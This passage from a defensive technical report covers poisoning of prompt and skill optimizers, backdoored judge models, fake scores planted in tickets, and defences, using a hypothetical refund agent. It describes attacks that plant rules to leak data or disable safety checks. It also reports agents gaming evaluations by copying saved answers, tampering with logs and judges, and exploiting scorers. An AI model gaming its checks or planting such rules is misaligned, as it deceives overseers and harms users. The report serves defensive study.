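A planted rule might accidentally reduce accuracy a little, but the shop may not be able to detect the loss. The average loss for BadEvolve was 1.1 points, well below the 3.9-point standard error in the refund build. If the candidates disagree on 15% of tickets, the shop would need about 5,000 tickets for a gap that small to reach two standard errors.

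SkillOpt's held-out check shows the same weakness in practice. In one series of five builds, the check rejected the planted rule only once. It tended to do so when the rule arrived in the same patch as other edits that lowered the score. (Lin and colleagues credit the SkillOpt they tested to Rao and Kalluru, not to the paper by Yang and colleagues with the same name. Luo and colleagues, who do cite Yang and colleagues, also got their rule into SkillOpt's skills.)

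Filtering the examples by success has the same weakness. In DSPy, for example, a run with a correct answer and a harmful extra step can pass the metric and end up in the prompt. *SkillPoison* (2026) exploits this to poison skills using only verified successful runs.

### Four places to break the chain

BadEvolve's breakdown by stage is also useful to a defender. For the attack to work, the optimizer must write the rule into a skill, the agent must load that skill, the agent must follow the rule, and following it must have the intended effect. The success rate is the product of the rates at each stage:

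$$P(\text{success}) = p_{\text{written}} \times p_{\text{loaded}} \times p_{\text{followed}} \times p_{\text{effective}}$$

where each rate counts only the cases that passed the stage before. Bringing any one of the four to zero defeats the attack.

In the SkillOpt case study on table questions, the attacker's rule entered the skill in only 40% of the early builds, but whenever it did, the agent loaded and followed it. SkillOpt ranks proposed edits, and it had been dropping the rule because the rule had no effect on whether answers were correct. That is a good reason to reject an edit, and a team could require every new instruction to show a benefit. This check is not enough by itself, because the attacker eventually disguised the rule as a normal step of the task and got it into 80% of builds.

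An agent can't follow a rule it never reads. In one A-Evolve experiment, a rewrite doubled the share of builds that contained the rule, but the attack failed completely because the agent never opened the skill containing it. The shop could use this by keeping skills narrow and having ordinary code choose the skill for each kind of request. The drawback is that useful lessons would no longer spread from one kind of request to another.

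The agent sometimes loaded a poisoned skill but did not follow its rule. Stating the refund policy in a part of the prompt that the search cannot edit might make this more common. This is a weak defense, though, because the shop wants the agent to follow its skills.

The payment tool can itself check the order record and block any refund that breaks a hard rule, such as one for more than the customer paid. This works no matter what the agent has read. The check can't help with decisions that depend on judgement, such as whether a vase arrived broken.

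Lin and colleagues didn't test any defences, so the measures below rest on evidence from related settings.

### Limiting what one source can contribute

The simplest protection is a cap on the number of tickets from any one source. With a cap of one ticket per customer, a dishonest customer can change the gap between A and B by at most two points, which is not enough to overturn a lead of three. Two customers working together could overturn it. The guarantee fails if the selection tickets are used for anything besides the final choice, because they can then also change which candidates exist.

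A shop with thousands of customers would lose almost no data to the cap, but a supplier with six large clients would lose most of its data. The cap also works only as well as the shop can recognise a customer, so the shop should count accounts that share a payment card or delivery address as one source.

Choosing tickets at random makes the attacker's job much harder. If the shop draws its 100 tickets from a month's 15,000 requests, an attacker has to file about 625 extra requests to get an average of four into the set. Engineers often prefer to pick interesting tickets by hand, but an attacker can write interesting tickets so that they get picked. Engineers can still add difficult cases if they check them by hand.

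The results for TBA suggest that a loose cap would do little against planted rules. Cutting the poisoned records from 20 to 5 reduced the success rate by only about a quarter, and Luo and colleagues didn't report results for fewer than 5.

### A validation set from a separate source

If customers can write to the development tasks, the shop can choose the winning pipeline using tickets that customers couldn't influence. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) studied this approach for hyperparameters, the settings a learning algorithm doesn't learn from its training data. It examined the setting that controls regularization, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely.

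When the training data was poisoned but regularization strength was tuned on a small trusted set, the search selected stronger regularization as the amount of poison increased, which limited the damage. The search acted as a defence in this case because the attack lowered accuracy and the trusted set revealed the drop.

In the same way, a trusted set would protect the refund build against planted tickets that favour a worse candidate. It would not catch a planted rule, for the reasons above. In the BadEvolve experiments, the attack succeeded even though the validation tasks contained no poison.

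The main drawback is the staff time required. Staff could write realistic tickets themselves, or take old ones and decide them again without seeing the original decision. At five minutes each, 660 tickets would take 55 hours. The trusted tickets also have to resemble real requests, because a search that selects on unrealistic tickets will choose an agent suited to those tickets.

### Looking for instructions that repeat

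An optimizer is more likely to add a rule to a skill if the rule appears in several different tasks. BadEvolve attaches the same instruction to all 20 of its poisoned tasks. When Luo and colleagues repeated their evidence on a single task instead of spreading it over many, the success rate fell from 51.7% to 36.9%.

A reviewer can look for this repetition. The shop can group similar sentences across tickets, sort the groups by how many customers used them, and have a person read the largest ones. Many will be harmless, such as phrases from the shop's own return form. The suspicious ones tell the reader how to handle a request instead of describing what went wrong with an order. It is also worth searching for near-duplicate tickets. That search would probably have caught BadEvolve as Lin and colleagues tested it, since each poisoned task was a copy of a clean one with text added.

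An attacker who knows about the check can vary the wording, and neither group tested whether a reviewer would still notice. The check also has to preserve genuine lessons. Trace2Skill favours recurring lessons by design, so repetition is a reason to read a passage rather than delete it.

The reviewer should then read the finished skill or prompt. In one of the table-question cases, the skills learned from clean tasks never mentioned a table's caption, while the poisoned skill had a step that depended on one. The reviewer should be just as suspicious of a rule that depends on something irrelevant to the refund policy. If the search copies tickets into the prompt as worked examples, there are few enough to read them all.

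Automated screening is less dependable. Luo and colleagues report that their poisoned skills got past skill scanners. They also ran the agent on two models with built-in safeguards. With the safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 53.9% to 43.3% on the smaller model but rose from 47.8% to 51.7% on the larger one.

If a review finds a planted rule, the shop should rebuild from clean tickets rather than rely on later learning to remove the rule. TBA still succeeded more than 40% of the time after up to five further updates on clean data. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026), whose attack poisons the execution records themselves, also calls for checking where experience came from before turning it into a skill.

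### Leaving out one source at a time

The shop doesn't need another search to find out how much its choice of winner depends on any one customer's tickets. It already has each candidate's score on each ticket, so it can remove one customer's tickets, add up the scores again and see whether the winner changes. Doing this for every customer takes seconds. If one customer's tickets decide the result, someone should read them.

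To find a planted rule, the shop has to repeat the build. It could divide its sources into ten groups, then run one build with all of them and ten more that each leave out one group. A rule that appears in the full build but disappears when one group is missing probably came from that group. At about $48 per search, as with FLOWBOT, the 11 builds would cost about $528.

But searches vary from run to run, so a rule may disappear by chance. Repeating each build three times would make the comparison more reliable but raise the cost to about $1,600. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues warn that checking the effect of individual training samples scales poorly, which is a reason to check them in groups.

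The method also fails if two groups each contain enough poisoned examples to plant the rule, because the rule remains when either group is removed. Grouping accounts by shared cards, addresses or sign-up dates makes this less likely. No one appears to have published a test of leave-one-source-out builds on prompt or skill search.

### Voting across separate builds

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The defence divides the training data into $k$ separate shards and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every new input. Since each record belongs to only one shard, adding or removing a record can change at most one vote.

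Suppose the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$. If ties go to the leading answer, the result can't change as long as the attacker adds or removes no more than

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

records. Altering a record counts as two changes, since it amounts to removing one record and adding another.

The shop could split its 100 tickets into ten shards and build one agent from each. If eight agents vote to refuse a refund and two vote to pay, the decision is safe against three added tickets. Sharding by customer instead of by ticket would make it safe against three dishonest customers, however many tickets each one files. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) uses a similar idea, training several models on different subsets of contributors and letting them vote.

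The guarantee also covers backdoors, assuming the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023).

Accuracy can fall severely because each model learns from so little data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small labelled images, 50 shards gave 70.2% accuracy and protected at least half the test images against nine added or removed records. With 1,000 shards, accuracy fell to 44.5%. On handwritten digits, which are easier to recognise, 1,200 shards gave 95.9% accuracy and protected half the images against 448 changes. The shop's agents might lose less accuracy, since they start from a capable model and a written policy, but ten tickets per agent is very little to learn from. The shop would also have to run ten agents on every live request.

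Fewer shards may be enough in some cases. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) found that ten shards sometimes gave stronger guarantees than 1,000. Its calculation used detailed knowledge of the models' internals and covered only false labels, so the refund build could not rely on it.

No one appears to have published a test of this defence on prompt or skill search. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) provides the closest evidence, extending the defence to models that generate text and call tools. In its experiments, splitting the data and voting reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. But Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned models on each shard instead of searching for prompts, and they describe the slow responses as an unsolved problem.

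Three difficulties stand between those results and the refund build.

- **Random searches.** The theorem of Levine and Feizi requires that the same data always produce the same model, which agent searches don't do. A weaker guarantee survives. If eight of ten agents refuse and at most three come from poisoned shards, then at least five clean agents also refused.
- **Shared parts.** Every build uses the same optimizer model, search software and starting prompt, and voting can't correct a fault in any of them. A shared validation set is safe only if the attacker can't write to it.
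- **Free text.** Votes are easy to count when the answer is "pay" or "refuse", but two correct replies to a customer may have no sentence in common. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) met this problem when combining answers based on separate documents. *SMSR* (2026) found that attackers can exploit votes that compare exact wording, and has a judge classify each answer before counting. The refund agents should therefore vote on the decision and let one of them write the reply.

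A shop that can't afford to run ten agents could vote on the instructions instead. It would run a search on each shard and put an instruction into the final prompt only if at least six of the ten searches produced it. An attacker would need tickets in many shards to plant an instruction. The shop would lose useful instructions that only a few tickets support, and someone would have to judge when two differently worded instructions mean the same thing. This version is untested, and it loses the mathematical guarantee.

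## Protecting the evaluator and its feedback

The evaluator can influence a build more than any single ticket can, because it determines how candidates are scored on every ticket. Suppose the shop replaced its code for comparing decisions with a judge model that scored every reply from 0 to 1. If the judge added 0.5 to B's scores on ten of the tickets that B had failed, B's mean would rise from 0.71 to 0.76, above A's mean of 0.74. In general, a bias of size $\delta$ on a share $q$ of the tickets moves a candidate's mean by $q\delta$.

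The number of tickets doesn't appear in that product, so a larger development set, which helps against planted tickets, doesn't protect against a biased judge. Capping each customer's share or voting across separate builds doesn't help either if the same judge scores everything.

In the actual refund build, where code compares the decisions, a judge can mislead the optimizer only through its comments. If the judge praises quick approvals on many tickets, the optimizer may turn that praise into a rule, because optimizers most readily make rules from repeated lessons.

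### What false feedback did to a prompt search

The most direct evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who used TextGrad with GPT-4.1 to optimize a prompt over 50 steps. Their tasks came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They used 100 for the search and 300 to measure how often the resulting system complied. The table gives the change in attack success rate from the start of the search to its worst step, so 0.48 means the system complied with 48 more requests in every hundred.

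| Condition | Change in attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful queries alone | −0.02 |
| Harmful queries, with correctness as the metric | 0.18 |
| A score for harmfulness, passed off as ordinary feedback | 0.48 |
| Fake scores written inside the queries | 0.23 |
| Fake scores written inside the queries, with 10% of the data poisoned | 0.10 |

Harmful queries alone did not help the attacker. The measure uses the worst step, so a negative value means all 50 prompts did better than the search's starting prompt.

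Changing the metric to correctness produced a rise of 0.18 without any false scores. A refusal hardly counts as a correct answer, which may be why the search drifted towards compliance. The shop could make the same mistake by scoring its agent on customer satisfaction, since most customers are happiest when they get their money.

An attacker has to control the evaluator to pass off a harmfulness score as ordinary feedback, but any customer can write a fake score in a ticket. The optimizer model reads queries and feedback together, so it may treat a fake score as real feedback. In the experiment, fake scores had about half the effect of controlling the evaluator.

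These results come from one model, and the measure exaggerates small effects. If an attack did nothing and the true rate stayed at 10%, each measurement on 300 requests would have a standard error of about 0.017, and the highest of 50 independent measurements would typically exceed the true rate by about 0.04. The changes of 0.48 and 0.23 are far larger than that. The change of 0.10 is harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues had no otherwise identical run without the fake scores to compare it with. Some of the rise may be due to chance or to the other 90% of the data.

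Studies like this often use a model to decide whether an answer is harmful, which adds another source of error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that such judges become less reliable on jailbreak attacks and on responses from unfamiliar models. A higher attack success rate may therefore mean only that the attack fools the judge more often.

On the other hand, HarmBench may understate the danger to the shop. Developers train models like GPT-4.1 to refuse dangerous requests, but not to refuse refunds, so false feedback might change the refund agent's behavior more easily. No one appears to have measured this.

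### Keep scores where tickets cannot imitate them

Zhao and colleagues tested one defence against fake scores. They marked the boundaries of each query so that the optimizer model could tell query text from feedback, and the change in attack success rate fell from 0.23 to 0.07. A change of 0.07 is not far above what chance alone might produce.

The markers are still text that a model has to interpret, and an attacker who knows a marker can forge it. The shop should generate a new random marker for each build and remove anything resembling it from the tickets.

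The search program can separate scores from ticket text more strongly when it picks the winner. It can store each score as a number in its own field, next to the ticket's ID, and rank the candidates by those numbers alone. If code computes the scores, a fake score in a ticket can't change any total. A judge model that computes them still reads the customer's text, so its input needs markers too.

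When the optimizer writes a new candidate, it receives tickets, scores and comments as one stream of text, so the separation can only be partial. The shop can still reduce how much ticket text the optimizer receives. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes PROCTOR, a system that ran prompt searches in production for contract analysis, compliance review and code-quality assessment. One model call, the critic, reads the failed cases and writes a diagnosis, and a second call drafts an edit from that diagnosis. In the refund build, the second call might receive a diagnosis that the agent had ignored the 30-day limit, but not the customer's message. A fake score could still mislead the critic, and Wahi reports on ordinary production runs, not attacks.

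### Check the judge, then pin it

An attacker can bias a judge before the search begins. Some companies fine-tune a judge on answers that people have rated, and Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned such training data in *BadJudge*. Their attacker adds a trigger to some examples and makes sure they have the top score. The trained judge then tends to give high scores to any answer that contains the trigger. In the experiments, the attacker also controlled the model being scored and made it include the trigger in every answer.

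The next table shows three levels of access. The trigger was a rare word, and 10% of the examples were poisoned. The judge scored answers from 1 to 5.

| Access | What the attacker controls | Example | Mean score before and after | Answers given the top score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The text of some examples | Someone posts pages that a developer later collects | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.25% |
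| Partial | The text and its ratings | A dishonest annotator | 1.35 → 2.96 | 25.0% |
| Full | The text, the ratings and the choice of examples to poison | Someone publishes a poisoned judge for download | 1.51 → 4.90 | 93.8% |

With full access, poisoning only 1% of the examples raised the attacker's mean score from 1.4 to 4.6. The minimal attack was much less dependable. When Tong and colleagues used a rare word as the trigger, scores rose by a point, but scores fell slightly when the trigger was a writing style or a sentence structure. The dishonest annotator did best with a writing style as the trigger, which raised the mean from 2.38 to 4.62.

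If the shop fine-tunes a judge on contractors' ratings, each contractor has partial access. If it searches for the judge's prompt instead, as Nubank does, the judge has its own development set, which needs vetting just as the tickets do. In either case, the attacker might not need to control the agent, because the search keeps any phrasing that raises the score. The search is unlikely to produce a rare word by chance, but it could produce a writing style that the judge favours.

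The best defence that Tong and colleagues tested was model merging, which averages the weights of two judges fine-tuned from the same base model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_B$$

Merging judges by averaging them dilutes the changes that produce the backdoor. In the full-access test, merging cut the attacker's mean score from 4.90 to 1.62, even though both judges were poisoned. Further fine-tuning left the score at 2.79, and adding worked examples to the judge's prompt left it at 4.65. Merging did not help against the minimal attacker, whose mean score rose from 2.33 to 2.38.

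*RogueMerge* (2026) presents several newer attacks that survive merging and reports that standard defences either fail against them or make the model much less useful. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes others, in which models that look harmless separately form a backdoored model when merged. Merging with a judge from an unknown publisher could therefore add a backdoor. Merging also requires the judge's weights, which the shop doesn't have if it rents a hosted judge.

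A team with a hosted judge can still test it from outside by scoring a small set of replies by hand and comparing the judge's scores with its own before each build. The set should include pairs of replies that make the same decision in different styles, because *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) inflated judges' scores across a range of benchmarks by manipulating style. If the judge clearly prefers one reply in a pair, the search may select pipelines that write in that style.

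Once the judge passes, the shop should pin its exact model version and prompt for the whole build and note both in the build record. Otherwise, a provider's update could leave A and B with different judges. The prompt matters as much as the model. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, cites tests in which changing only the prompt template shifted judges' robustness by up to 40 points. Pinning ensures that the judge the shop checked is the one that scores the candidates, but it doesn't remove a bias, and no one appears to have tested it as a defence.

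Rewriting the judge's instructions is a less dependable remedy. Wahi tried this over four rounds with a judge of code quality, and its exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge give its reasons before the score then raised agreement to 51.9%. Wahi calls this the most effective change, but it produced only three more matches out of 54 than the original prompt, and a model had written 39 of the 54 reference scores.

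Another idea is to have the judge work out its own answer before it reads the candidate's, so that a persuasive reply can't sway it. This works only if the judge is good at the task. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that this method made results worse on a task the judge couldn't solve.

### Compare metrics that fail for different reasons

Searches also exploit weak evaluators when there is no attacker. In one compliance suite that Wahi describes, the optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

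Another search, meant to improve a judge of code quality, replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the scoring program silently filled in a 3 each time. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original judge's scores, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search promoted the placeholder prompt.

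Wrong reference answers also did lasting damage. A data-loading fault had labeled a contract compliant even though it lacked the required tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge counted that as an error, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes gaming of the evaluation function as a frequent failure in its study of people who use AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving code. In one user's experiment, the system improved its score by redefining what the length of a list meant.

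Gaming can become less common as a search continues. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a line of agents that a search had selected by their benchmark scores. On programming tasks outside that benchmark, the rate of gaming fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for a much later one, although the search had never measured gaming. The comparison agent designed by people had a rate of 39%.

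The shop can catch much of this by tracking a second metric with different weaknesses. For example, code could add up the money each candidate pays out on tickets where the policy forbids a refund. If the judge's scores rose suddenly, like the jump from 23.1% to 80.0%, and nothing else improved, the shop would have reason to read some of the agent's replies.

A second judge can help if it doesn't share the first one's faults. In the full-access test by Tong and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave an average score of 1.61 to the answers that the poisoned judge rated 4.90. Two judges fine-tuned on the same contractors' ratings might both give such answers high scores.

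Extra metrics add little compute when they reuse the same outputs. In one 100-case run that Wahi measured, the evaluation used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing failures, writing the edit and reviewing it used about 15,000.

A second metric can still mislead about the cause of a problem. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran the optimizers GEPA, TextGrad and MIPROv2 and counted violations of requirements that the target metric ignored. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, while citation validity fell by 10.7 to 41.6 points.

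Most of this apparent trade-off came from a limit of 200 tokens per response. The optimized prompts made the model reason at length before answering, so many responses hit the limit before reaching the answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, accuracy rose further and the loss of content quality stayed below one point. Two simple rules for accepting or rejecting prompts also failed the standard that Han and Kim set in advance. When two metrics disagree, the shop should read the responses before it rejects a candidate.

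*Harmony Harness* (2026) applies the idea to a search over coding agents. It treats security as a separate objective and measures it on tasks the search isn't optimizing, so a gain in the main score can't hide a loss of security. The shop could likewise count forbidden payments on a separate set of tickets.

A model can also inspect each candidate for signs of gaming. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a separate agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation. If the code exploits the scoring, the search cannot use that candidate as a parent, which keeps the exploit from spreading.

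But the inspector is also a language model and can make the same kinds of mistakes as a judge. Wahi has a model review every proposed edit, but fixed rules can override its approval. These rules limit how much an edit can change, and reject edits that tell the agent to read files or alter the required output format. If an accepted edit lowers the pass rate, the search undoes it.

In about 50 rounds, these checks and related alarms recorded 13 problems. Six were edits that the reviewing model had approved but that made the agent worse, in one case cutting its pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Fixed rules can therefore catch problems that a reviewing model misses, but only problems someone anticipated.

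### Run the scoring outside the candidate's reach

Some candidates can change their own scores. The risk is greatest when the optimizer writes code, as in Hu and colleagues' method, because the evaluator has to run that code to score it.

The simplest failure is leaving the answers where a candidate can find them. In some of the early runs Wahi describes, agents with file access found saved results from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in a contract suite, while the same skill passed 68.1% in a clean environment without tools. Across six suites, agents that copied answers always scored 100%, and clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

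Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate tampering in *Singularity-Bench*, a benchmark in which agents build parts of an AI system, such as a training program or a server. The researchers at first scored the results with Harbor, a widely used framework. Three language models proposed ways to cheat and a fourth carried them out, and attacks succeeded on all six tasks. Harbor keeps the agent in a restricted container and scores the results in a more privileged one, but the scoring container still has to run code the agent wrote.

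Adding a judge model with a systematic checklist did not eliminate the problem. Some candidates altered the logs the judge relied on, and others used their code to interfere with the judge directly. Some left harmless-sounding explanations in their files, which the judge accepted.

Zhou and colleagues then built an extension called Breakwater, which separates the candidate from the scorer in five ways:

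- It compares the environment's programs before and after the agent's work, and fails the submission if they differ.
- It sends the agent's model calls through a router that blocks unauthorized ones.
- It stops every process the agent has left running before the next stage starts.
- It records the agent's activity in an external log that the agent can neither read nor change.
- It runs the submitted code in a restricted container, separate from the one that does the scoring.

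Breakwater caught all the attacks that Zhou and colleagues list, including 22 that had worked against plain Harbor and six that had worked against Harbor with a judge. This is good evidence for separating candidates from the scorer, but weaker evidence that these five measures are enough, because an attacker who knows about Breakwater would design attacks specifically for it.

Tampering is especially harmful in a search because the damage can persist. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later versions inherit the altered components, so the effects can build up over successive rounds. *Harmony Harness* deals with this by saving a copy of the scoring files before every edit and restoring them afterwards. It also keeps the held-out tasks out of the candidate's environment.

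The refund build can use a simpler version of this separation. A candidate receives a ticket and returns a decision and a reply. A separate program, running under an account the candidate can't use, holds the reference answers and calculates the score. If the decision is missing or unreadable, the ticket should count as failed. If the evaluator returns no score, the build should stop, because a default score could make a failed evaluation look like an improvement.

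### Keep a final test the optimizer never sees

None of these measures will catch every exploit, so the shop should keep some tickets out of the search entirely and test the pipeline on them. Such a test might reveal many false gains. In the first version of the work behind *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents improved a proxy score without improving the real task in 73.8% of optimizations on KernelBench, a set of programming tasks for graphics processors, and in 46.8% on ALE-Bench, which tests algorithm design.

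The final test needs a different scorer from the search. If a judge wrongly favours B during the search, it will probably favour B on the held-out tickets too, and the test won't reveal the mistake. The shop could score these tickets with code, or have staff score the replies without knowing which candidate wrote them.

Wahi splits each large enough suite into training and held-out cases once, before the search begins, and never shows the held-out cases to the models that propose or review edits. The program that runs the search reads only the overall pass rate. On the largest suite, one search raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is a difference of only two cases, though Wahi takes the similar gains as evidence of real improvement.

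The search program in that design checks the held-out pass rate after every round to warn of overfitting. If an engineer stops or restarts the search because of that rate, the held-out cases influence the result. The shop should therefore use its final tickets only once, on the candidate it intends to release. If that candidate fails and the shop searches again, it needs new tickets for the next final test.

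At least one of the final tickets should be impossible to pass honestly. Wahi got this idea from an error in the contract suite, where one reference answer required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. The agents that had copied the answers passed that case, which exposed them. The shop could write a ticket whose reference answer includes a random code that appears nowhere in the order or the policy. An agent that returns the code must have seen the answer. This ticket should stay out of the development set, where the optimizer might try to learn from it. It won't catch an exploit designed to fail it.

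## Limiting what execution logs can teach the pipeline

The shop can read its 100 tickets before a build begins, but an execution trace doesn't exist until an agent has run. Systems such as Trace2Skill turn traces from trial runs into standing instructions, and others learn from agents that are already serving users. If the shop does both, and learns from a month of its live agent's traces before it builds the next version, every customer who asked for a refund that month has a small influence on the next agent's instructions.

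Promotion is the step that turns the record of one case into a rule for later cases. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* breaks it into three parts. The record has to get through whatever filter precedes the optimizer. The optimizer has to credit the behaviour in the record as a reusable lesson, when it could have dismissed it as an accident. The behaviour then has to survive the summarising and merging that produce the finished skill. If any of these fails, the skill stays clean. (BadEvolve's breakdown treats all three as a single stage, the writing of the rule.)

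In the refund build, several traces might show the agent skipping the usual request for a photo and the case closing without complaint. The filter would keep these traces because the decisions were correct. The optimizer would then attribute the smooth outcomes to the skipped photo and write into the merged skill that photos are unnecessary. A check on who produced the skill would pass, because the shop's own optimizer did write that sentence.

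### Three records in a batch of 30

PoisonedEvolution, the attack that *When Experience Becomes Instruction* introduced in August 2026, targets this step. It was aimed mainly at SkillClaw, a system designed to learn from many users at once (Ma, Yang and colleagues, *SkillClaw*, 2026). SkillClaw pools users' sessions and groups them by the skill each one used. A model then refines the skill, creates a new one or makes no change, and every user receives the result. Ma and colleagues pool sessions because one user seldom provides enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a personal fix, but pooling also lets a stranger's sessions change every user's agent.

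The attacker supplied three of the 30 records in each batch. They could read the existing skill but not the other records or the optimizer's instructions. Across six optimizer models and four harmful behaviours, such as leaking data or switching off safety checks, the behaviour the attacker wanted appeared in 546 of 600 skills. In Trace2Skill, where the attacker supplied the same share of records, it appeared in 369 of 600.

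The number of attacker records seems to matter more than their share of the batch. In batches of 30, one record succeeded in 5 of 25 trials, two in 21, and three in all 25. In batches of 100, three records still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials. One record in 30 and three in 100 are almost the same share, but the success rates were 20% and 88%. A larger development set therefore protects the choice of winner much better than the wording of a skill.

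The optimizer's model and its task also made a difference. With GPT-5.4, 70 of 100 SkillClaw skills contained the behaviour, while with two other models all 100 did. Instructions to disable safety checks entered 146 of 150 skills in SkillClaw but only 28 of 150 in Trace2Skill, which in this test analysed failed runs to identify the missing step that explained each failure. Disabling a check is rarely the missing step in a failed spreadsheet task. Instructions to delete source files still entered 124 of 150 skills, so a narrow task keeps out only the instructions that don't fit it.

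The researchers got these figures with SkillClaw's optional quality checks turned off. One judges session quality, and the other tests new skills before they are published. Ma and colleagues ran a check of the second kind every night of a six-day trial, comparing the old and new versions of a skill on that day's tasks. It accepted changes on only six of the 19 occasions when the optimizer proposed any. A check that strict would probably have stopped some poisoned skills too. But it measures only task success and stability, so a useful edit could still pass with a harmful step in it, as long as that step didn't disrupt the task.

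The harmful instructions also pointed to dummy addresses and temporary folders, and no agent carried them out. The researchers examined only the text of the skills, so 546 in 600 is how often the optimizer wrote the rule down. It is unknown how often an agent would have obeyed it.

### Screen records before the optimizer rewrites them

A reviewer has less evidence that a record is bad after the optimizer has rewritten it. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 65 poisoned traces to SkillX, which distils traces into skills. The traces described harmful actions in ordinary business language, such as calling the transfer of private data a backup. A language model acting as judge flagged 98.5% of the traces as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX made from them. In a second system, Anything2Skill, the judge flagged 100% of the traces and 44.4% of the skills. The same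 model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, did all the extracting and judging.

Part of the fall in SkillX may come from a change in what the judge counted. The 65 traces produced 264 skills, about four each, and some of these were harmless on their own. For example, one trace produced a skill for listing a user's songs and a separate skill for emailing the list to a "backup" address. If every trace had produced exactly one harmful skill, a perfect judge would have flagged about 25% of the 264. Even on that assumption, the actual judge missed more than half of the harmful skills.

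Harmless-sounding names and descriptions hid some of the remaining problems from the judge. In samples of 30 SkillX skills, it flagged 36.7% when given only their content and 10.0% when also given their names and descriptions. Anyone reviewing finished skills should hide the names and descriptions first.

Screening the traces themselves is better, while the original wording is still there. When Ying and colleagues reviewed the SkillX skills after extraction, they blocked only 9.2% of the poisoned ones. Attacks then succeeded on just one of 15 tasks, but this result is partly circular because the model that chose which skills to remove also helped decide what counted as a successful attack.

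Screening won't catch every attack, because attackers can disguise a record before they submit it. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested a judge on stored memories whose untrusted origin the attacker had hidden. The judge stopped every attack only at a setting that also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest tested setting that let all legitimate actions through, 25.9% of attacks succeeded. Screening is even harder in the refund build, because a plea for leniency doesn't look malicious.

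The shop also shouldn't let the screen rewrite its own rules after each attack. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that correctly identifies an attack, learns too broad a rule from it and then refuses legitimate actions. A fraudster who lied about a broken vase could make the screen reject every honest report of breakage.

### True successes can teach a false rule

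*SkillPoison*, an attack published in October 2026, uses records that contain no malicious content, so screening for such content cannot detect it. Each record shows an agent correctly completing a real task with a behaviour that was appropriate in that case. The attack leads the optimizer to keep the behaviour but drop the conditions that made it appropriate.

Suppose the refund policy lets staff pay without a photo when an order cost less than $10. Correctly handled tickets about cheap mugs could teach the agent to pay any refund without a photo, even one for a $400 lamp.

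The experiments used two skill-learning systems and three kinds of task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, judging whether two sentences mean the same, and writing data-analysis code. An attack counted as successful only if it made the agent fail, in the intended way, a task it would otherwise have solved. The highest success rate, 95.71%, was for Trace2Skill on judging whether two sentences mean the same. On that task, the rate for AutoSkill, which retrieves skills as it needs them, was 17.86%. When GPT-5.5 replaced the default model, rates ranged from 17% to 52% across the six combinations of system and task.

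This attacker had far more power than a customer. They chose the 15 records the system used to make the skill, and attached notes explaining how the behaviour had led to success. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the attack cut AutoSkill's accuracy from 94% to 24%, but when the same attack was run without the notes, accuracy was 96%. On the coding task, leaving out the notes made almost no difference. The shop should therefore discard any explanation of a success that comes from outside, including a customer's account of why an earlier claim was approved.

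Many search methods filter execution records by success, and *SkillPoison* shows how little this establishes. A correct outcome is evidence that the behaviour suited that case, but not of how far the behaviour generalises. Requiring a higher success rate won't help when every record is already correct.

Tests just outside a rule's proper conditions are more useful. The attack on Trace2Skill cut accuracy on the sentence-inference task from 92% to 13%. A drop that large is easy to notice, but the researchers had chosen test cases on which the planted shortcut fails. If the shop tested only on cheap mugs, it would see no loss. For each new rule, the shop could find tickets that narrowly miss the rule's condition, such as a $12 order without a photo, and check whether the candidate still handles them properly.

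The optimizer can also use such cases to correct the rule. *Skill-V* (2026) uses failures to narrow conditions that are too loose, and successful counterexamples to widen those that are too strict. In tests of ordinary performance rather than resistance to attack, its agent succeeded on 95.3% of tasks, compared with 67.2% when it revised skills from failures alone.

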